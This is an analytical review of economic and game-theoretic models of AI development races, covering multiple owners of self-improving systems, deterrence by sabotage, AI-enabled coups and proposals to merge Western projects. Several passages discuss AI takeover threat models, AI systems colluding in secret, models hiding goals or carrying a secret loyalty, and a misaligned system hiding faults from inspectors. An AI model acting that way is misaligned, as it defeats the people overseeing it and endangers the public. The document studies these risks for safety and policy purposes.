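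A developer in the lead might not use that lead to slow down. In the 2013 model it always does, because it gains nothing by finishing early and knows exactly how far it can slow down without losing. A real company that pauses gives up revenue, and it may be wrong about how close its rivals are.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which can develop at any speed from zero to full at any moment. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's grows, so the leader has a reason to keep developing. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a steady rate that is slower than full-speed development. While the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

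If the leader pauses and the follower does not, the lead shrinks and eventually disappears. Whether the leader pauses therefore depends on what it expects to happen once the follower catches up. If it expects both firms to stay at the threshold from then on ("pacing"), it may well pause. If it expects the rival to race on regardless, pausing brings a short period of safety but loses the lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing immediately and 0.3396 by first slowing down until the rival draws level. It therefore races, although the difference is only 1.5 per cent.

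In this model, the outcome depends on how the danger of racing, expressed as an equivalent constant rate, compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of pacing. The higher one is the extra profit growth that one firm gets by racing when its rival's course is fixed. In the same example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the danger is below 0.5, firms that start level at the threshold cannot keep to a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, perpetual racing and pacing are both equilibria, but both firms would prefer pacing. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but perpetual racing is not.

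So a serious enough danger can make selfish firms slow down. But a leader that is already far above the threshold keeps racing forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while still being exposed to disaster. This weakens the hope that a leader would use its lead to recover from a dangerous position. However, firms in this model can only wait for safety research to advance, whereas the usual argument for a lead is that the developer would use the time for safety work. The model also has only two firms, so it cannot show what adding a third would do.

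### Whether more information helps

In a result they called surprising, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams that know nothing about anyone's capability are never more dangerous than teams that know something, and are often much safer. In the table, two teams with µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5 take full precautions if they know nothing, but run a 42 per cent risk if they know everything. A weak team that knows more may see that it needs to gamble, and a leader may see that another team is close behind.

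Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, firms develop systems internally for some time before releasing them, so rivals find out about them late. A firm that secretly abandons the safe pace can therefore build up a lead before anyone responds. If safety advances at half the speed of full development and the delay is six months, that firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. A longer delay makes cheating more tempting, and for intermediate levels of danger there is a maximum delay beyond which firms no longer keep to the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay.

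The two results conflict because the models allow firms to do different things. Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to one another, so information can only change how much risk they take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up when a rival does, and the prospect of that response keeps both slow. Real developers watch and respond to one another over months and years, so the later model seems the better guide to whether they should be able to see each other's progress. Armstrong's 2013 result is more relevant to a final sprint that ends before anyone can react.

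The earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, models firms that can stop for good, which removes any further risk of disaster. When each firm gets only very unreliable news about the other, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. None of these equilibria exist if both firms can see everything. If each firm thinks the other is too unlikely to be rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

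Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also studied information in technology races between countries. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the paper examines how investment in safety changes when competitors have different capabilities and incomplete information about them. This relaxes one of the least realistic assumptions of the 2013 cases, that teams know a capability either perfectly or not at all.

### Adding more competitors

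*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does. Firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. This can be rational if dropping out would not protect a firm from a disaster that a rival causes. Mergers can improve matters in some circumstances.

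Gan tries to quantify why competing labs move so fast. In his model, three competing labs go through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each lab puts into research, set only for the labs' joint benefit, would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. The labs themselves would therefore be better off under the limit.

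The labs exceed that pace for two reasons. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, a third if there are three labs, and each wants to win the commercial prize. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total danger by 8.3 points on Gan's scale, on which a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe is 139 points. A lab that counted a third of the danger and was motivated only by impatience would refuse the delay only if it reduced the total danger by less than 0.75 points. The desire to beat the other labs must account for the difference between 0.75 and 8.3 points.

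That conclusion follows partly from how Gan set up the model. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project's scenario and chose the strength of the contest so that labs would race at that speed. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest fits. The share of the excess risk that he attributes to the contest also varies from 44 to 65 per cent when he averages over the order in which he removes the two causes.

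In Gan's model, adding labs makes each lab race harder, provided the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. One lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

Gan's most unexpected result is that labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they all published their findings about capabilities at once. Nobody could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them closer to danger. In the 2013 model, a lead of zero is the worst possible position, because the second team can overtake by being slightly more reckless. The lead is also zero in Gan's case, but no lab can gain one by being more reckless. Gan accepts that real open releases differ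 from this ideal, because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. His model also covers only the speed of development, not what other people might do with the published findings.

Models also differ in who suffers from a disaster. The Anh Han, a computer scientist, has worked with several co-authors on evolutionary models of AI races, in which competitors tend to copy successful strategies instead of calculating the best one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a related game by Domingos and Han. Two companies play at least five rounds, and nine on average. In each round, a company can play safe, which advances it one step at some cost, or play unsafe, which advances it one and a half steps. The company further ahead at the end wins a prize. Each unsafe round a company plays raises the chance of a setback that wipes out its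 earnings but doesn't affect its rival. A single unsafe round is enough to beat a rival that always plays safe, so competition can tempt companies to take risks even when they would bear all the losses themselves. In Armstrong's and Gan's models, the shared danger gives companies an additional reason to take risks.

### When racing stops being the best choice

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a much simpler model in *Against racing to AGI*. Two countries each decide whether to race. The authors begin with payoffs that represent the views of people who favour racing, then change them one at a time as their argument proceeds. The payoffs for one of the countries are:

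| Assumption added at each step | Neither races | Only this country races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing wins dominance | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A mutual race risks catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Restraint allows cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), yet both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Adding the risk of a shared catastrophe lowers the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, but with these payoffs racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does.

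Doubt about dominance lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is correct if "dominant" means strictly better whatever the rival does. But racing is still never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races, so even a slight suspicion that the rival will race would favour racing. This changes only at the last step, when restraint brings the benefits of cooperation. A country then does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

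The matrix arguably understates the paper's own case. If racing makes a developer less careful, as the paper argues, that should reduce the payoff for racing alone as well as for racing together. However, only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter, and it is hard to tell from an order how large the risk of catastrophe would have to be.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) attaches probabilities to a similar choice. A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. In the simplest case, two countries are evenly matched, and a country that races alone is certain to win. If both observe a moratorium, each can expect 1 − *W*/2. A country that breaks it can expect 0.85, so breaking it is the better choice only if *W* is more than 0.3.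 If racing raised the country's chance of winning only from 50 to 75 per cent, *W* would have to be more than 0.45.

The main question is therefore how bad it is to come second. Someone who thinks the loser would be at the winner's mercy should put *W* near 1, and then a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe does not deter racing. Someone who expects the loser to catch up within a few years should put *W* much lower, and self-interest could then be enough to sustain a moratorium. Mistrust might still end it, because in the same simple case a country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too, for any *W* above zero.

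Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it unrealistic to assume that a rival is certain to race, because the rival is less likely to race if the country holds back and may be provoked into racing if it does not. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. In 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that China still did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

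## Conflict between owners of self-improving systems

The 2013 race model ends when the first team succeeds, so it doesn't cover what several owners of AGI might do to one another. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd argues that even obedient AGIs would lead to disaster if enough people owned them.

### Herd's argument

The argument starts from the premise that the first AGIs will obey their owners. Developers might instead try to build a system that cares about everybody's welfare, but Herd expects them to choose obedience because people who run AGI projects like power. Obedience is also probably easier to achieve, partly because an owner can correct an obedient system's mistakes. But an obedient AGI would also carry out a vicious owner's orders.

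He then assumes that nobody stops further projects. The first owner could try to use its AGI to prevent anyone else from building one, which AI safety researchers call a "pivotal act". If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI will have no miraculous weapons for this. It would have to break into rivals' computers, sabotage their work and then monitor everyone to prevent new projects. The attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try it. A government would be more likely to try, but the risk of nuclear war would also be higher.

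The number of AGIs grows, and each can soon improve itself. Eventually one owner tells an AGI to hide, grow and take over. The AGI builds factories that can copy themselves, underground or away from Earth if necessary. It uses their output to make itself more intelligent, and develops weapons until it has one that will work. Better network security does little to stop an AGI that has left the network. Herd thinks that whoever does this first probably wins.

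He calls this a non-iterated prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a repeated game, players have a reason to cooperate because a cheat can be punished in the next round, but here a successful attack leaves nobody able to punish the attacker. The name fits only owners who would rather rule alone than live in peace with rivals. An owner who prefers peace is in something closer to a stag hunt, and would attack only out of fear that somebody else was about to. The argument therefore depends on at least one owner wanting to rule alone, or on enough fear among the rest, and both become more likely as owners are added.

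Herd thinks humanity could survive with a handful of such systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely. Some invented numbers show why he might hold both views. Suppose each owner has a 1 per cent chance of attacking in any year. With five owners, the chance of an attack is about 40 per cent over ten years and 92 per cent over fifty. With 100 owners, it is 63 per cent in the first year alone. A small group could also lower the risk over time. If each owner's yearly chance halved every year, as inspections and trust built up, the total risk from five owners would be about 10 per cent, however long they waited. Owners with similar values might jointly stop everyone else from building AGI, or run a worldwide search for hidden factories. Herd hopes that encryption could protect people's privacy during such a search, but doesn't know whether it can.

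After discussing the essay with readers, he changed his mind and now thinks the danger is so obvious that the first owners will probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spreads, even if the attempt is risky. He would therefore expect a gamble by one or a few leaders rather than a world with many armed owners. The essay *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that the case for forcibly shutting down other projects is flawed, and that holding such a plan harms the institution itself.

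### Tyre's conditions

Whether the first attacker wins depends on how such systems would fight. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre reaches a conclusion similar to Herd's but states two conditions for it. First, there must be a way of fighting in which attack is easier than defence or a small advantage in intelligence outweighs a large disadvantage in resources. Second, it must be possible to prepare such an attack with few resources or without being noticed.

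Tyre explains the tradeoff between intelligence and resources by imagining two AI systems, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other 150, that each command a fleet of drones. He asks how many extra drones the less intelligent system would need to win. If it needs only a few more, people and weaker AI systems could protect themselves by controlling most of the world's factories. If it needs a thousand times as many, being even slightly behind is very dangerous.

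The requirement that the weapon be cheap or secret matters because states can sometimes ban a weapon they cannot defend against. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons because building them takes scarce uranium and a complicated development process. If a weapon were as easy to make as the bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment, governments would have almost nothing to control.

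Tyre thinks that if no method of fighting met both requirements, a large number of reasonably aligned systems could defeat attacks even by the most powerful system in the world, provided that the best system was not too far ahead of the second best and the systems did not collude. But he doubts that the world will be so fortunate. The attacker chooses the method and needs only one weak point, so defenders have to be strong everywhere. Even if defence had the advantage at first, the next generation of AI might invent something that reversed it within months.

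One of Tyre's readers objected that history contains few weapons that strongly favour attack. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to crush it. German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the First World War, but winning at sea wouldn't have won the war. Tyre replied that most aggressors want to seize things rather than annihilate their opponents, and that people may forget the most one-sided conflicts because they end quickly or never begin. He was unsure how much this settled. His reply poses a problem for Herd's argument, because the owners in it are people who presumably also want a world worth ruling. But Herd thinks an owner who feared being attacked first might accept enormous damage.

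### Whether self-improvement makes a small lead decisive

An attacker that relies on superior intelligence needs a large enough gap in capability between itself and its rival. As in the earlier example, a three-month lead makes the leader eight times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every month, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks. If doubling takes four months, the same lead makes it only 1.7 times as capable.

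A leader stays eight times as capable as its follower only while growth stays fast. In a hypothetical case, capability doubles every four months until AI takes over a developer's research, then every month for half a year, then every four months again because the easy improvements have run out. The follower goes through the same stages three months later. The leader's advantage climbs from 1.7 times to eight times over the first three months of its fast growth and stays there for another three. Nine months after its fast growth began, the advantage is back to 1.7 times. A leader that wanted to dominate its rivals would have to do so during the few months when its advantage was large.

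Improvements also arrive in steps rather than by smooth doubling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, highlights the "generation time", the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to produce. If a generation takes four months, a rival three months behind is never more than one generation behind, and is level for one month in every four. If a generation takes two weeks, the same rival is about six generations behind. A short lead therefore becomes a large gap only if the generation time is much shorter than the lead, or if a single generation brings an enormous improvement.

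In some economic models of self-improvement, capability rises to infinity by a fixed date. Ord proves that if improvement happens in separate steps, this is possible only if the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. He illustrates this with an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running twice as fast, they double it again in one year, then in six months, and reach infinite speed after four years. If the time per generation never falls below some minimum, capability can't become infinite by any fixed date, no matter how much each generation improves. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up for a while, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

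He does not find this very reassuring. Self-improvement would still widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. Even if AI made research only ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

The multiples also depend on how one measures capability. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but because that scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. No scale for general capability is obviously the right one. "Eight times as capable" is therefore little help in predicting who would win a war until somebody can answer Tyre's question about the drones.

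### Evidence that the loop exists

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. They define this as AI progress that continues to speed up even if the number of researchers, the computing power used for training and other outside inputs stop growing. In their model, it happens if

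*r* × *e* × *k* > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which puts *r* at about 1. The factor *k* measures how much AI capability responds to better algorithms. It is estimated at about 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. The remaining factor, *e*, measures how much research productivity increases with each additional point on that index. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, *e* must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

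Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that *e* has been 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, which makes the product about 0.6. On these figures, AI speeds up AI research, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They also find ample evidence that *e* has been rising, and do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold.

The result is sensitive to figures that nobody knows well. One of the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If everything else is unchanged, that figure raises *r* to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7 per cent, which the present 9 per cent already exceeds. But companies have begun to use far more computing power to run AI agents for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in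 six months. If total research effort is therefore growing more than threefold a year, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

The evidence about productivity comes largely from people's own reports. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview puts the figure at about four times. Anthropic also measured how many lines of code its engineers added to its products, and the number per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think the upward trend is clear but the size of these gains is hard to interpret. Eight times as many lines of code need not mean eight times as much progress, especially if AI writes longer programs than people would.

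An acceleration could also stop soon after it began. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the total would fall only by half, and further progress would have to come from the other process at the old speed. The supply of computing power for experiments may also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. More capable AI researchers might still have to wait for experiments to finish, and a developer that is behind but has more chips might then catch up with a leader that has better AI.

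What the AI gets better at also matters for Herd's argument. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Progress might speed up only on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as making code run faster. A developer could then be far ahead at designing AI without being much better at running factories or fighting wars. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

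### How several systems might restrain one another

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, that several superintelligent systems would probably be safer for humanity than one. The systems they consider pursue their own goals and seek power, unlike Herd's obedient ones. If each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values and one defeats all the others, there is a 90 per cent chance that humanity is at the mercy of a misaligned superintelligence. If a large number survive, about a tenth will be aligned. People might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

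The example assumes that systems succeed or fail independently. If they all have the same fault, none will be friendly to people, however many there are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that the systems might fight one another for a long time, causing civilian casualties. They accept that if lasting conflict is likely enough, humanity might do better to gamble on a single system. On balance they prefer several, but they call this judgement tentative.

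Rivals can restrain a leader by combining against it, and how well this works depends on the size of the leader's advantage. Suppose four followers are each three months behind the leader, and that strengths simply add up. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is about 1.7 times as strong as each follower, and any two of them together are stronger than it is. If capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as strong as each follower and could defeat as many as seven together, so the four could not hold it in check. The followers would also have to notice the threat and agree to act in time.

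Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a simple model to ask when more than one system would survive. The first AGI attacks every rival as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence. Let *L* be the lag between the two, *A* the time needed to prepare an attack, and *D* the time needed to prepare a defence. Only one system survives if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

The lag is added to the defender's time, so the defender has to be faster than the attacker by more than the lag. In one example, the average lag is 60, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3. If these are days, the attack is ready after 6 days and the defence after 63, so a single survivor is almost certain. In another, the lag is 15, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3. The defence is ready after 18 days, well before the attack, and the chance of a single survivor is about 0.3 per cent.

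If both AGIs take the same time to reach the point where they can attack or defend, that time does not affect the outcome in the model. But self-improvement could still decide the outcome by shortening *A* and *D*. In the example with a 15-day lag, if both systems became ten times faster at preparing for war, the attack would take 3 days and the defence 0.3 days. The lag would still be 15 days, so the attacker would now win easily.

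Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink as more organisations try to build AGI, which makes it more likely that several systems survive. In this case, more developers might prevent a monopoly, but that helps humanity only if the surviving systems do not then fight.

They also question whether attack will always be easier than defence, at least in cyber warfare. Suppose a network has 100 security flaws. If attacker and defender each find one at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the attacker has found a flaw the defender missed. If both have the resources to find all 100, the defender can repair everything. Heavy investment may therefore favour the defender. Tyre would answer that an attacker who could not win in cyberspace would attack by other means.

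### Collusion and the gradual loss of influence

The case for several systems depends on their continuing to restrain one another, because if they colluded, humanity would in effect face a single opponent. Tyre made the absence of collusion a condition, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident showed that copies from one developer can cooperate in secret. Systems from different developers would have a stronger reason to collude if fighting would do them great damage. They might agree to divide the world's resources according to their strength, and keep that agreement better than governments keep theirs, perhaps by inspecting one another's programs.

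Aligned systems might be parties to such a bargain and could insist on a share for people. The size of that share would depend on what they could threaten to do if the others refused. In the example with 10 per cent aligned systems, the other 90 per cent might lose less by conceding something than by fighting, but they might also win a fight easily. Obedient systems seem less likely to collude against their owners, though their owners could collude against everyone else.

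People could lose influence even if every system obeyed its owner and no one fought. *Against racing to AGI* lists "gradual aligned AGI takeover" among the catastrophic risks. Competition pushes people to hand more decisions to AI, because an organisation that waits for human approval is slower than one that does not. Each step makes sense for whoever takes it, but eventually people no longer control the economy or the government. A single owner would face less of this pressure.

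The effect can be large even if the systems that serve people are only slightly less competitive. Suppose half of the world's AI systems reinvest everything and double their resources every year, while the other half spend some of their gains on what people want and grow by 90 per cent a year. The second group's share falls from 50 per cent to 37 per cent after ten years and to 7 per cent after fifty. People would still be far richer than before, but they would depend on the restraint of systems that did not serve them. A tax or rule on every system could prevent the decline, but only if somebody were strong enough to enforce it.

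### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way to prevent a final conflict by ensuring that nobody gets far enough ahead to win it. Under this arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Because every state expects this, none tries. States would use spies to track one another's progress. If they saw a threat, they could start with cyberattacks or interference with chip supplies and escalate as far as missile strikes on data centres and power plants.

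Hendrycks and his co-authors expect an informal version to arise without a treaty, because no superpower would wait while a rival gained the power to dominate it. They want states to make the arrangement more stable by announcing in advance how they would escalate and by leaving their AI facilities vulnerable. States might also share control of switches that could turn off a dangerous project. The aim is for all states to advance at a similar, regulated pace.

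The scheme needs a small number of rivals. If every state watches every other, two states produce two cases of one watching another, five produce 20, and twenty produce 380. Any of these could lead to a false alarm. The rivals' projects must also be visible, since nobody can threaten a data centre whose location is secret. Finally, the rivals must have enough to lose that a threat will stop them. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore combines deterrence with measures to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states.

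Deterrence by sabotage favours few owners, but it works against a long lead. From outside, a developer that plans to spend a year's lead on safety work looks much like one that plans to spend it on conquest, so a nervous rival might sabotage either. Anyone who wants a careful developer to stay well ahead therefore has to explain why its rivals would allow it.

A common criticism is that states would not know when to act. *towards mutually assured cooperation*, an essay that recommends a shared international AI programme, argues that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive. A state that waits for proof may act too late, so it has a reason to strike early. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that states might attack on the mere belief that a rival is making progress. Such an attack would do damage even if the rival's AI were years from being dangerous.

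Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, also think that states that believe AGI brings a decisive advantage have an incentive for preventive war. The incentive is especially strong when a rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. They still count carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing, because the prospect of sabotage might persuade a state that racing is not worthwhile.

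Better algorithms make the targets harder to find. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, a project that fills 27 data centres today will fit into one after three years. Saboteurs might also destroy the buildings but miss a copy of the weights. And a self-improving system might advance mainly through software changes, without new construction that satellites could photograph.

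Sabotage also takes time to organise. Spies have to notice the change, analysts have to interpret it, and political leaders have to accept the risk of retaliation. Meanwhile the target would keep improving, perhaps fast enough to be too capable to sabotage by the time the order came.

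## The dangers of one developer far ahead

Deterrence by sabotage assumes that states fear a foreign developer with a long lead. People in the developer's own country may have just as much reason to fear it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. The paper considers AI systems well beyond today's, which would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers.

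They do not estimate how many people would try this. Possible motives include vanity, ideology, and a sincere belief that somebody must take charge to prevent a global catastrophe. That belief could tempt even a careful developer. A director who was sure that a competitor was about to release a lethal system might feel obliged to seize control first.

### How a lead could become a coup

Even dictators need soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough, but plotters still had to find soldiers willing to take part. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

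Advanced AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. If robots that obeyed only the head of state replaced soldiers, the head of state could order them to surround the legislature without persuading a single officer. Strikes in protest would achieve little, because AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less economic reason to keep its citizens prosperous. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a related "tail risk", in which AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions.

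An AI system could also appear to serve the public while secretly serving one person. Davidson and colleagues describe how a chief executive might replace the company's researchers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until the company's systems were running military equipment. Researchers have already built models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but Davidson and colleagues call such deception basic and easy to discover. Building in a secret loyalty unnoticed would be very hard today because it takes a lot of technical work by people who might object, but automating the research would remove those people.

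Finally, a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast that the largest AI company could have enough chips in 2030 to do about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a system as able as a top expert. Even a million copies would give one person a larger expert staff than any government has.

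They describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and these depend on a lead to different degrees:

| Route | Must the military already rely on AI systems? | Does it take a developer far ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| One leader has command of the military's AI systems | Yes | No |
| The military's AI systems have a hidden loyalty | Yes | No, but a lead makes detection harder |
| Somebody hacks the military's AI systems | Yes | Probably, in hacking ability |
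| Somebody secretly builds a robot army | No | Probably, in weapons research and manufacturing |

A president could buy obedient robot soldiers from any of five equally advanced companies, so competition would not prevent a coup from the top of the chain of command. The remedy is to divide control of the robots among many officers. Competition offers more protection against robots with hidden loyalties. If the military bought from several suppliers, no single supplier could secretly control the whole force. This would work only if the suppliers did not all build on the same underlying model. Rival companies would also have experts capable of finding a hidden loyalty.

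For hacking and secret manufacture, the size of the lead matters more than the number of developers. Having five companies offers little protection if one is so far ahead that the other four cannot defend against its systems. And if the country with the leading developer were also far ahead of every other country, the winner of a coup there might dominate the world. Davidson and colleagues think such a regime could last indefinitely, because AI systems could keep pursuing its goals long after its founders died.

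### A fault in the only leading system

A single leader is also a single point of failure. If its system is misaligned, nobody else has an equally capable system to find the fault or fight back. The leader's own engineers might use AI to inspect the new system, but an AI with the same fault could hide what it found. A military that bought all its AI from the leader would have the fault throughout its forces.

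*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation would spend less on trying to break its own systems than a whole industry would, and so would be easier for a deceptive AI to fool. If each outside team had a 30 per cent chance of spotting a hidden fault, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one of four independent teams spotted it. But that assumes the teams can examine the system, and competitors rarely let each other examine unreleased models. While a company uses a dangerous system only internally, its rivals may be no more able to find the fault than the public. The rivals would be more useful once the system escaped or attacked, if defence was feasible at all.

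A long lead also helps by giving the developer time to look for faults. That time is valuable if a fault is hard to find but the developer's own staff could find it with six more months of work. It may not help if they have a blind spot, in which case a second team with different methods would be worth more.

A human coup could also end in an AI takeover. Davidson and colleagues note that plotters might unknowingly use misaligned systems and hold power only until those systems took it for themselves. One reply to the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the means of seizing power and could not easily use other people to keep it under control.

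### Merging the Western projects

The US government could create a single leader by merging all the Western projects or shutting down all but the most advanced. In their earlier Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar considered how this proposal would affect racing, theft and concentration of power.

A merger would end racing between Western companies, though teams inside the new project might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar thought this benefit might be smaller than it looks. Regulators could slow companies down without a merger, for example by requiring approval before they train a much more capable system. Competition can also improve safety when companies scrutinise each other's products or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

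Davidson and Hadshar were unsure whether a merger would lengthen the American lead over China, but guessed that it would intensify the race, because China would speed up and try harder to steal model weights. They expected a merged project's better security to stop weaker thieves more often than it would stop China, which has great resources. One reader objected that better security would make theft harder for China too.

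They were more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Without a Western competitor, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have poorer access to advanced AI. The project would also be closer to the government, because a president can supervise one project much more closely than five.

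Davidson and Hadshar concluded that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it could lead to a coup or a permanent dictatorship. They called this a best guess, but thought it was a mistake to be very confident that a merger would be good. They also thought the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement mattered more than the choice between one project and several.

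They also explained how they could be wrong. The government might be able to secure one project but not several. Regulation might fail to restrain competing companies. China might be unable to speed up, perhaps for lack of chips, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead. They had seen no convincing safeguards against a coup, but somebody might design some. The danger from misaligned AI, which they put below 10 per cent, might be large enough to outweigh the danger from concentrated power.

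Whether a merger lowers the overall risk depends heavily on that last estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger cuts the risk of an AI takeover by two fifths but adds three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 5 per cent, the merger removes two points of risk and adds three, but if it starts at 30 per cent, the merger removes twelve and adds three. The break-even point is a starting risk of 7.5 per cent, or 30 per cent if the merger cuts the takeover risk by only a tenth. Davidson and Hadshar doubted that a merger would reduce the takeover risk significantly, so someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely than they do could still agree with them.

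The strongest reply in the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's note was that a merger would slow everything down, which is an advantage if safety researchers need time. Davidson and Hadshar had listed bureaucracy only as something that might shrink the lead over China. One of them accepted that a slowdown could be a benefit, but did not want one that also made the developers less competent. One commenter offered American fusion research as a precedent: many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, then funding went mostly to one expensive reactor design and progress became very slow. Another answered that fusion may have centralised because it was hard, and that better materials and electronics explain its recent revival. The Manhattan Project is a poor test of whether mergers slow progress, because there was almost no Western work on a bomb for it to merge.

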